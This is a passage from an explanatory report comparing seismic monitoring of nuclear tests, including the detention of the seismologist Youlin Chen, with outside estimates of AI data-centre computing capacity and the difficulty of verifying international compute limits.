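By this reasoning, the findings that cleared the Soviet Union and Russia should keep their full weight despite the American money behind the field. A State Department contractor's confirmation of the accusation against China would deserve more caution. Money is only one source of pressure. Some of the government's critics favoured a complete test ban, and their findings deserve similar caution where they helped that cause. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute with Moscow showed how people can misuse technical arguments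 to promote a political agenda, in this case continued testing. Paine was hardly a neutral observer, since he worked for the NRDC, which had set up its own stations near Semipalatinsk.

Capture by the sponsor is easier to find in the choice of research questions. The Air Force's university programme gave high priority to identifying and locating events, moderate priority to estimating magnitude and low priority to detection. The National Research Council lists Eurasia, Africa, the Middle East and South America among the programme's subjects. A sponsor worried about foreign tests had good reason to choose these regions but little reason to pay anyone to check whether the United States was keeping its own promises.

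Sponsors also influence how many independent experts there are. In the early 1990s ARPA spent most of its remaining seismic budget on the prototype data centre for the CTBT, and universities became less involved. The Air Force's university programme, which Congress had set up with money taken from ARPA, partly reversed the decline. But the programme had budget trouble every year, and many leading seismologists stayed away. For 1997 the government planned to spend $8.8 million on outside research into test monitoring, down from about $12 million a year, even though the work now covered radioactive particles and sound in air and water as well as seismology.

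As a result, the field is small and the same people keep reappearing. Richards worked on the Kara Sea event, the disputed 2010 North Korean event and both academy studies. Eugene Herrin served on both the military's seismological advisory panel and the CIA's 1997 review. These specialists know the subject better than anyone, but several reviews by the same circle are weaker evidence than the same number by unconnected reviewers. If the reviewers all rely on one formula or one set of reference explosions, they can all make the same mistake, as users of the Nevada yield formula did.

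### The arrest of Youlin Chen

Chen, who is 54, left China for the United States in 1998 and became an American citizen in 2011. He worked for a government contractor. The State Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory paid for his research on North Korean tests, according to Eric Lebson, a former national security official who advises the family. Chen did the work with Chinese academics, using publicly available Chinese data, and has never had a security clearance.

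In autumn 2024 Chen went to China to visit family and lectured on his research at two universities. According to the Foley Foundation's *Dr. Youlin Chen*, officers of the Beijing State Security Bureau arrested him at the airport on 5 November, before his flight home, and accused him of espionage over his research for the US government. The authorities charged him on 1 May 2025. His senator, Ed Markey (2026), says Chen could not see his lawyer for 434 days. Espionage carries a sentence of up to life in prison, or death in especially grave cases.

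Most of what the public knows about his detention comes from his wife, Yufang Rong, who is also a seismologist, and from groups that campaign for detained Americans. Rong told Landay that interrogators had questioned her husband more than 100 times about the seismic signatures of North Korean tests. She said that early in his detention guards made him sit on a hard stool all day, that he could not get his diabetes medicine, and that he had lost 30 to 40 pounds. American diplomats have visited him several times, but always with Chinese officials in the room.

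Chen's supporters suspect that China wants his knowledge. Lebson believes it hopes to get better at muffling its own underground tests. Lebson's organisation, Global Reach, said in ABC News' *Family says US seismologist has been detained in China* (2026) that Chinese officials probably want to learn how the United States detects tests. Both explanations are possible, because a researcher knows things that China could not learn from his papers, such as which methods failed and what his sponsors asked him to do next. But both are guesses about motive from people working for his release. The arrest came 15 months before the public accusation over the June 2020 event, so it cannot have been a reply to that accusation, though Washington had voiced suspicions about Lop Nor since 2019.

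In March 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio designated the US scientist Youlin Chen as wrongfully detained by China. The US government considers the charge against him meritless. China's foreign ministry said in July 2026 that there was no "wrongful detention", according to CBS News' *China rejects report that U.S. scientist Youlin Chen is being wrongfully detained* (2026), and has since maintained that the judicial authorities are handling the case according to law. No court has tried Chen, so outsiders have not been able to examine the evidence for the charge.

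President Trump raised the case with Xi Jinping in May and September 2026. *Wife of detained Chinese American scientist hopes Trump brings up his case* (Tang, 2026) quotes Rong as hoping that Trump's personal involvement would settle it. At the November summit in Shenzhen, an aide raised it instead, Trump told Reuters in an interview carried by AsiaOne as *Trump says aide raised with Chinese side detention of two Americans* (2026). Chen was still in custody on 20 November, more than two years after his arrest. *Trump administration says it's weighing new penalties against China over jailed Americans* (ABC News, 2026) reports that American officials were considering a stronger travel warning and, as a more distant option, a formal designation that would allow financial sanctions. Rong hopes Chen will be released before Xi visits Florida in December.

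### Why openness did not protect him

In the United States, Chen's open data, published papers and lack of a clearance are evidence that he was not a spy, but they may help him much less in a Chinese court. Human-rights groups say that China's state-secrets law lets officials classify public data retroactively, so a researcher could be in trouble for holding records that were open when he collected them. The State Department also warns that Chinese authorities may treat routine research and data collection as a threat. Fox News' *Rights group says US geologist released from Chinese prison after 8 years* describes the earlier case of Xue Feng, another Chinese-born American. He worked for an energy consultancy, and a court sentenced him in 2010 for illegally gathering information about China's oil industry.

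An accused state also has some reason to wonder whom a foreign seismologist is working for. *Seismograph diplomacy* recounts that when the United States gave standard seismographs to other countries in the 1960s, it presented the network as basic science and did not disclose its full surveillance purpose. The network gave host countries good instruments and researchers worldwide good data, but a government that knows this history may be slow to accept that a project is purely scientific. Chen's sponsors were a military laboratory and the department that judges China's compliance with the test ban. Their involvement explains suspicion of his work, but it does not make his published research espionage.

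Joint research now faces pressure from both countries. Markey fears that Chen's treatment will deter other academics from working with Chinese colleagues. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Statement on the Wrongful Detention of American Dr. Youlin Chen* (2026) concludes from the case that Congress should scrutinise such collaborations more closely. Either response would probably leave foreign seismologists with fewer Chinese partners and one less route to China's own seismic records. Xi's invitation to 100,000 young Americans to study in China over five years will not reassure specialists in nuclear tests.

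### Safeguards in use

Open data is the most effective protection against capture, because a sceptic can repeat the work without trusting whoever paid for it. The records from KEV, the Finnish research station, made this possible in 1997. Published code adds to this protection by letting a critic rerun the whole calculation and see which choices changed the answer. Neither helps when AFTAC keeps data secret or China does not release it.

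Mixed funding works only if the funders have different interests. The Phillips Laboratory had seven contributors in 1995, all part of the US government. The academy's 2002 study had a better mix of government and foundation money. Naming the sponsor on the cover, as Chen's paper did, at least lets readers take the sponsorship into account.

Replication is most convincing when one team comes from the accused country and the other does not, as with the Norwegian and Russian analyses of the Kara Sea event. It does not always bring agreement, as with the North Korean event of 2010, but when both sides publish their methods, others can see where they differ. A similar exercise for the June 2020 signal would need Chinese and foreign teams to analyze data from the nearest Chinese stations. Collaboration like Chen's joint work on North Korea could have led to such an exercise, but his colleagues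 abroad now have good reason to avoid Beijing.

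## How outsiders estimate AI computing capacity

Companies train and run AI systems on large numbers of specialised chips, and they often keep secret how many they have and how they use them. Outside groups called compute trackers estimate companies' computing capacity, or compute, from public evidence. Like the analysts who study nuclear test sites, they rely heavily on satellite images. Their task is easier in one respect, because a data centre, the building that houses the chips, stands in the open for years and constantly gives off heat, while a nuclear test is over in an instant.

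The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates for individual data centres and explains how it makes them in its *Methodology*. The firm SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells it to companies, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). FAS adds that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to interpret satellite images, which makes that step hard for others to repeat.

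Trackers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. To compare different chips, they convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. Epoch uses the H100's speed of 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI training. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same measure but cautions that memory and software also affect how useful a chip is.

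### Finding a site

Epoch learns of most data centres from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. If it knows only the town or county where a data centre is located, its analysts search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of newly cleared land there. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

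From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch looks for a combination of three features:

- Cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, usually a row of diesel units beside the building.
- An electrical substation nearby, which in China is often inside a building of its own.

The cooling equipment is the hardest part of a large data center to conceal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that a large site needs massive chillers to keep billions of dollars' worth of equipment from overheating.

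Free Sentinel-2 images are sharp enough to show when builders cleared the land and put up the buildings. Epoch buys the sharpest commercial images to count the fans on each cooling unit.

Permits add details that can't be seen from above. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number and power of its generators. Their combined power often matches the most electricity the site can use, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly often much lower, so Epoch checks it against other evidence. Tax agreements, grid operators' announcements of large new customers and company reports can also help. However, permits describe plans that may change, and many places outside the United States publish much less.

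Trackers estimate chip sales separately. Epoch uses companies' revenue statements and earnings calls to work out who owns how many chips, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* describes. These totals help show which chips a company probably had when a building opened.

### From fans to chips

Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the capacity of a site's cooling equipment indicates how much power its computers can draw. Epoch studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity depends closely on visible features, such as the number and diameter of the fans. It then calculates

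IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead,

where IT power is the power available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Multiplying the IT power by a further factor, 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless there is better evidence, gives the power of the whole site.

Epoch's estimate of the cooling capacity of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, can be checked against a permit. Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW by standard conversions. The two figures differ by less than 1%.

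Most estimates are less exact. According to product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. These checks somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted it to fit the same reference data. Epoch also estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 95% would be within a factor of about 1.7. That is slightly less precise than the factor of 1.5 to 1.6 that Congress's advisers expected in 1988 for seismic estimates of large Soviet tests at an uncalibrated site.

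Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size. A standard Amazon building can house tens of thousands of chips, but the model doesn't work on these buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

Combining several sources gives a better estimate. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch had six estimates of each building's power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. It settled on 147 MW.

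Epoch estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the processors, memory and networking around it. If Epoch doesn't know the type of chip, it infers one from the owner's recent purchases, assuming that chips go into service about three months after sale.

### A worked example

Suppose that a site can draw 100 MW, of which 80 MW reaches the computers, and that it is full of H100s. An H100 itself uses about 0.7 kW, and the equipment around it brings the total to about 1.4 kW. The number of chips is

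80,000 kW / 1.4 kW = about 57,000.

To estimate how much computing the site could do in a training run, assume that each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, that the run achieves 40% of that peak, and that it lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. The total is

57,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million = about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

For comparison, California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

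The speed of 10^15 is roughly the H100's peak with 16-bit numbers. With Epoch's 8-bit figure, the answer would almost double to 3.5 × 10^26 if the run still achieved 40% of the peak.

The type of chip matters even more. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in China has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) found in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Nvidia's GB200 system did 2.6 times as much computing per watt as a Huawei system using the 910C, the main chip at Horinger. For Google's chips, Epoch's *Google Omaha* gives 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW today and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. The table applies these ratios to the same 80 MW and counts each H100-equivalent as 10^15 FLOP per second.

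| Chips in the building | H100-equivalents | Computing in 90 days at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, as at Horinger | 38,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Nvidia H100 | 57,000 | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Google, as at Omaha in 2026 | 67,000 | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Nvidia GB200 | 99,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Google, as projected for Omaha in 2028 | 183,000 | 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

The same building could therefore do almost five times as much computing with the last set of chips as with the first. An error in the power estimate of a factor of 1.4 either way matters much less, and would put the H100 site anywhere from 1.3 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A tracker who measures the power well can still be badly wrong about the computing if they guess the wrong generation of chip.

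The other two assumptions, 40% use and a 90-day run, don't come from images. If the run achieved 30% of the peak and lasted 60 days, the H100 site would do half as much computing, 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, which is below the Californian threshold. The building would look the same from above in either case.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Epoch applied the method to a data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, although outsiders have access to few permits in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Epoch excluded the buildings in the northern zone because they have few cooling towers and so probably do not contain powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, it found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment and estimated their IT power at 286 MW.

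A finished building may still be empty, so the analysts looked for signs of activity. In one image, what looked like condensed water vapour hung above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", because a satellite records different colours a fraction of a second apart and a moving blade appears in a slightly different place in each. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that one building was running by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August 2026. Epoch expects the fourth to start in late December. The first three dates depend on when a satellite took a good picture. The second building still had a crane over it on 5 March and was running in the next image listed, on 12 May, so it could have started at any time in between.

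Epoch also reduced its power estimates because server racks in the Horinger area are reportedly only about 76% full. That leaves about 170 MW for the three working buildings. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's estimated sales, and assumed four months between sale and use, to calculate that the buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100, so the total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

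The upper end of that interval is almost four times the lower end, so the estimate would be of little use for checking an exact declaration of chips. But it is precise enough to support Cottier and Bye's claim that one of China's largest AI sites is far smaller than the largest American one. They estimate that Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that they rank as the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Even at 141,000 H100-equivalents, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, or a quarter if Epoch had also overestimated Colossus 2 by a factor of two.

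The Horinger estimate is less informative about China's total computing capacity. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but a country can also spread its chips over many smaller sites. They thought the Horinger estimate plausible partly because it would account for only 11% of the 910C chips sold. This check is not fully independent, because the sales figures are also Epoch's estimates and Epoch used them to help identify the type of chip. Counting the chips inside the buildings would test the estimate directly.

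### DeepSeek's training cost and chips

Satellite images played almost no part in the dispute over DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In December 2024, the company reported that the final training of its V3 model had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $5.6 million. Many people took this to be the full cost of developing the model and doubted that it could be so low. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, in servers worth well over a billion dollars.

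Outsiders can check whether DeepSeek's figures fit together. By a common rule, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a piece of text, often part of a word). V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek said that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

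An H800, like an H100, has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so 2.788 million chip-hours could supply at most 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek would therefore have needed to achieve about a third of the peak, which is quite believable.

DeepSeek published the model, so anyone can confirm the number of parameters, but nobody outside the company can confirm the number of tokens or the hours. The calculation therefore shows that the stated run was feasible, but cannot show whether the company reported it truthfully. The two sides were also partly talking about different things. DeepSeek's report said that the cost left out earlier research and experiments, and a company could own 50,000 chips and still use only 2,048 for one final run. The calculation resolves most of the apparent contradiction over cost, but not the question of how many chips DeepSeek had.

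Satellite images would have been little help. At 1.4 kW each, 2,048 chips need about 3 MW, far too little to stand out. Even 50,000 chips would need only about 70 MW, and they could be spread across several sites.

Later evidence came from a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder discussed the company's computing infrastructure in unusual detail. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the transcript, and also whether Meituan, another Chinese company, could plausibly have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, as it claimed. A leak can reveal details that satellite images can't, but outsiders have to judge whether the transcript is genuine and whether the founder was telling investors the truth.

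### The gas turbines in Memphis

In Memphis, Tennessee, a photograph contradicted an official's claim. Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus data centre there in 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, reports in *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* that in January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines. On 9 April the law center photographed the site from an aircraft and counted 35.

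The mayor, Paul Young, said of the turbines, "There are 35, but there are only 15 that are on," and added that the others were being stored on the site. PC Gamer's *Musk's Colossus data center for Grok* quotes his remarks from a local television station. On 24 April the law center photographed the site again, this time with a thermal camera, and 33 of the turbines were giving off a lot of heat.

The thermal images showed that, when they were taken, about twice as many turbines were hot as the mayor had said were on, and turbines in storage do not heat up. As PC Gamer notes, the images show only one moment, so they can't show how many turbines were running on the day he spoke or how often all 33 ran. The law center was also a party to the dispute, but that matters less for a photograph than for an opinion, because other people can count the hot turbines themselves.

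The images could not show whether the turbines were legal. The county health department said temporary turbines needed no permit, and in July 2025 it approved the 15 turbines. By then xAI had removed the turbines that lacked permits, after the law center threatened to sue. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that even portable turbines require permits.

A similar argument followed over Colossus 2. In January 2026 xAI said it was running 27 turbines without permits for the project. The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* gave a much higher number that July, almost all of them across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The headline goes a little too far. The two counts were about six months apart, and SELC reports that xAI added six turbines in March alone, so the later count doesn't show that the January figure was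 false when xAI gave it. In November a federal court refused to dismiss a lawsuit over permits for the Southaven turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*), but it has yet to decide whether xAI's owner, SpaceX, broke the law.

Analysts who track computing capacity can use working turbines as evidence of how much power a site uses, but not of which chips use that power or what the chips are doing.

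### What the methods miss

An image of a data centre does not show whether its chips are training a new model, answering users' questions or doing something unrelated to AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Infrared images may show that a data centre is in use, because its temperature stays within a narrow range all day. Epoch AI sometimes doesn't know which company is using a data centre, because AI companies' contracts with data centre owners are often secret.

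Estimates of a whole country's compute have the same problem. In a second *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, subtitled *A Demand-Side Analysis*, ChinaTalk calculated from AI use in China that the country would need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips ran at only 20% of capacity on average, the total would be 2.8 million (558,000 / 0.2). The fivefold range comes from one assumption about how heavily the chips are used, which outsiders cannot observe.

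Epoch focuses on the largest data centres and warns that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant share of the world's AI compute. A developer could also split one project among several small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still help detect this. It recommends combining satellite images with inspections of suspicious sites.

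A company can rent chips in another country over the internet, so a map of data centres shows where the chips are but not who controls them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, but Chinese companies can also use chips abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), cites an estimate that China has remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents this year, about 12 times the capacity of Horinger, and will have access to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Such estimates are rough because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* therefore gives only an upper limit, based on all the compute that might be for rent, and a lower limit, based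 on known deals.

The main published measure of what trackers miss comes from Epoch, which compares the compute at the sites in its database with the total it expects from worldwide chip sales. The database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The share was about 27% in July, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes. Coverage seems to be improving quickly, but Epoch could still be missing 21% to 70% of the total.

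This figure is a share of compute. Epoch looks for the biggest data centres first, so it has probably found a smaller share of the sites. Coverage is also uneven, since most sites in the database are American. A country with few public permits and little local reporting will have more undiscovered sites than the worldwide figure implies.

Comparing two trackers' lists would give a separate estimate. Suppose one tracker knows of 60 sites and another of 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second tracker has then found 40 of the first one's 60 sites, or two-thirds. If it has found two-thirds of all sites, there must be 75 in total, five more than the 70 on the combined list. This method assumes that the trackers search independently, but they read the same news and buy similar images, so they will tend to miss the same sites and the true total will be higher than the estimate. Outsiders also cannot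 easily compare SemiAnalysis's list with Epoch's, because SemiAnalysis sells its data privately.

These figures don't measure how well trackers would find a site its owner was trying to hide. Most companies in Epoch's database want customers, investors or permits, so they have reasons to reveal where they are building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that governments could adapt the geophysical methods they already use to detect underground construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could evade a treaty by putting its chips under the sea, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them. Nobody had previously made a serious investigation of how detectable such a site would be.

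## Whether outsiders could settle a dispute over AI computing

No treaty in force appears to limit how much compute anyone may use for AI, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI sets no such limit. The US-China plans and agreements described below also give trackers no number to check. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's term for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to share good practice in testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the Shenzhen summit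 he said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

American companies have also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). California's threshold of 10^26 operations is binding, but it determines which developers have duties and does not forbid larger training runs.

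### Which limits trackers could check

Researchers have drafted limits that a treaty might adopt. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or limiting AI development, four of which specify thresholds. Training would be forbidden above a "strict" threshold and would need a licence or monitoring above a "regulated" one. The strict limits on a whole training run differ by a factor of a thousand.

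The table converts these limits into amounts of equipment, assuming H100 chips that each use 1.4 kW, including supporting equipment, and run for 90 days at 40% of peak speed.

| Training compute | Role in the proposals | H100 chips | Power for the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Strict limit in one | 320 | 0.45 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | Strict limit in one, regulated threshold in two | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
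| 10^27 FLOP | Strict limit in two | 320,000 | 450 MW |

A 450 MW site would be larger than the four buildings at Horinger, and trackers would probably know about it already, but a 0.45 MW site would fit in a corner of an ordinary building. The proposal with the lowest limit also forbids more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, which 32 chips could do in 90 days without satellite images revealing it. Even the highest limit is easier to evade than it appears from the table, because a developer willing to wait a year would need only about 79,000 chips and 110 MW, and could split them between sites.

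Two of the proposals also limit processing speed, to 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP per second. Speed is closer to what trackers estimate, because it depends on which chips are installed and not on how long they run. But if a treaty applied the higher limit to a whole site without specifying a number format, whether the site complied could depend on the format used. Epoch's central estimate for Horinger, 81,000 H100-equivalents, comes to about 0.8 × 10^20 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, which is under the limit, and 1.6 × 10^20 with 8-bit numbers, which is over it.

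Even if the number format were settled, trackers could not say whether Horinger exceeds the limit of 10^20. With 16-bit numbers, Epoch's 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 × 10^20 to 1.4 × 10^20. Trackers could say with some confidence that Horinger exceeds the lower limit of 10^19.

Trackers could judge an alleged breach only if the accuser named a site and a period, and the treaty defined exactly what counts toward its limit. The limit would also have to be well outside the trackers' margin of error. If it applied to training rather than capacity, someone would need records of how the chips had been used.

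### The two fields part by part

| What an arbiter needs | Nuclear tests | AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| A signal nobody can switch off | Seismic waves, which a tester can muffle but not recall | Heat and power use, which other computing also produces |
| A worldwide open sensor network | Thousands of seismic stations that record continuously | Satellite images taken at intervals, many of them for sale only |
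| Known past events for calibration | More than 2,000 tests, some of known yield | Permits and company figures, with few independent chip counts |
| An agreed discriminant | P/S ratios, depth and others, weaker for small events | None that works from outside |
| A trained community in many countries | Seismologists almost everywhere, most of them studying earthquakes | A few small groups, the best known of them American |
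| A clear definition of the forbidden act | Any nuclear explosion, however small, though the treaty does not define the term | No agreed limit |

The most serious gap is the lack of a discriminant. Earthquakes and explosions produce different seismic waves, but a chip turns electricity into heat whether it is training a model or answering users' questions. The pattern of power use over time might help distinguish the two uses, since demand from users falls at night while a training run continues. But a company can fill quiet hours with other work, and only the company and its electricity supplier have the meter readings.

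Continuous recording is important because it lets outsiders check allegations about past events. When Yeaw named a minute in June 2020, seismologists could examine recordings of that minute almost six years later. Nobody keeps a comparable public record of each data centre's power use. If a government alleged that a company had carried out a forbidden run two years earlier, trackers would have only the images that satellites happened to take at the time.

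Earthquake research also keeps seismologists employed in countries that will never accuse anyone of nuclear testing, and in the accused states themselves. In 1997, when Russia was the accused state, a Russian centre analysed the Kara Sea event alongside NORSAR. AI tracking has no similar second use to keep experts employed in such countries. If American groups supplied all the evidence against a Chinese site, Beijing could dismiss even sound evidence as coming from the accuser's side.

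The test ban forbids nuclear explosions themselves, whereas a compute limit restricts dangerous AI development only indirectly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that an ideal agreement might restrict such development directly, perhaps through international approval of a developer's case that its system is safe. Because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough for that, the paper uses the compute spent on a model's initial training as a proxy. A developer could therefore exceed the limit with a harmless model or stay below it with a dangerous one. Trackers could at best show that a developer had exceeded the limit, not that its model was dangerous.

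### An unknown chip is like unknown rock

In the 1980s, analysts overestimated Soviet yields about threefold because they applied the formula for the Nevada test site to Semipalatinsk, where the rock required a different constant. Analysts tracking AI computing can make an error of similar size if they assume the wrong type of chip.

Epoch estimates that Horinger's three working buildings have about 170 MW for their computers. If the chips there are Huawei's, as Epoch thinks, and run at 40% of their peak, the site would need about 357 days to perform 10^27 FLOP. Nvidia's GB200 does about 2.6 times as much computing per watt, which would shorten the time to about 137 days. A government that believed China had smuggled in GB200s could therefore allege a breach after five months, while a critic who assumed Huawei chips would reply that the site could not have done half the work by then. Both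 would be using the same images, as both sides in the Soviet dispute used the same seismic records.

A calibration of computing per megawatt goes out of date because companies replace their chips every few years. Rock doesn't change, so once the Joint Verification Experiment had tested the formula for Semipalatinsk, the result was useful for every earlier explosion nearby. Epoch expects the computing per megawatt at Google's Omaha site to rise 2.7 times between 2026 and 2028. An analyst who still used the 2026 figure in 2028 would underestimate the site's computing by almost as large a factor as the Nevada formula overestimated Soviet yields.

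A similar experiment would still help. A company could let outsiders count the chips at one site and compare the total with an estimate they had published beforehand. Several such counts, in both the United States and China, would show how reliable the stated confidence intervals are. Trackers have checked their estimates against permits, but a permit for cooling equipment does not list the number of chips at a site.

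### What trackers could do in a dispute

Trackers could refute false claims about large sites. Suppose a government alleged that Horinger contained a million H100-equivalents. Even with GB200s, that would take about 810 MW, nearly three times the power that Epoch estimates for all four buildings. Epoch's estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so this one is unlikely to be too low by a factor of nearly three.

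Outsiders could also set upper limits on computing, as seismologists did for explosive yield when no signal arrived from India's tests of 13 May 1998. A site with 100 MW of GB200 computers, running continuously at full speed for 90 days, would perform about 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers. If the GB200 is the best chip available, a site of that size cannot reach 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. This reasoning needs no discriminant, because the limit holds whatever the chips are used for. Outsiders would still need to know the best chip available and the numerical precision the treaty counts.

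A public baseline of dated estimates for each large site would be useful before anyone made an accusation. A later reviewer could use it to check whether a building existed, had cooling equipment and was giving off heat at the time in question. The estimates would also be harder to dismiss as partisan if a tracker had published them before the dispute began.

The case against giving trackers this role is strongest for small or hidden sites. Epoch's database covers about 46% of the world's AI compute. If a secret site were as likely to be in the database as any other compute, its absence would only cut the odds that it exists by about half (a factor of 0.54). An owner trying to hide the site would make it less likely to be included, so its absence would be even weaker evidence. Seismologists can calculate a network's detection threshold for a given place, but nobody has calculated one for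 hidden data centres.

Trackers also cannot confirm much. They might establish that a site was large enough to break a training limit, but the company could reply that its chips had been serving customers. The company holds the records that could test this claim, including job schedules, network traffic and saved versions of the model. An accusation about training would therefore often remain unresolved, even with perfect images. A government that tests a nuclear weapon can keep similar records secret, but scientists in other countries can detect seismic waves from an underground explosion.

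### What the verification proposals leave to outsiders

Most proposals solve this problem with checks inside the data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification, including security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Governments or an international body would run most of these. Outsiders could only study satellite images, which could point inspectors to undeclared sites, and test whether the monitoring equipment works as promised.

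Cryptography might one day let outsiders do more. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement about a calculation is true without revealing the calculation, so a company could in principle prove that a run stayed below a limit while keeping its methods secret. According to the same proposal, existing versions do not hide a model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive. Someone would also have to check that the company had submitted proofs for all its chips.

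Another approach is to track the supply of chips, since a hidden building can't breach a compute limit without them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* concludes that a secret undersea site with the capacity of 100,000 H100s is feasible but much harder to hide than the alternatives. Satellite images and supply records together would probably reveal its construction, but the finished site would be much harder to find. An ordinary industrial building would be easier to disguise because chips could arrive in normal shipments and staff could come and go without attracting notice. Outsiders are therefore most useful during construction and could miss a data center installed in an existing building.

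*How to Catch a GPU* notes that the four proposals without thresholds concentrate on verification mechanisms and leave the limit open. Researchers can reasonably divide the work this way, but the choice of limit affects how it can be verified. Outside trackers could contribute a good deal to verifying a limit of 10^27 FLOP, while verifying a limit of 10^24 would depend almost entirely on inspectors, chip records and insiders.

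### Access on a company's terms

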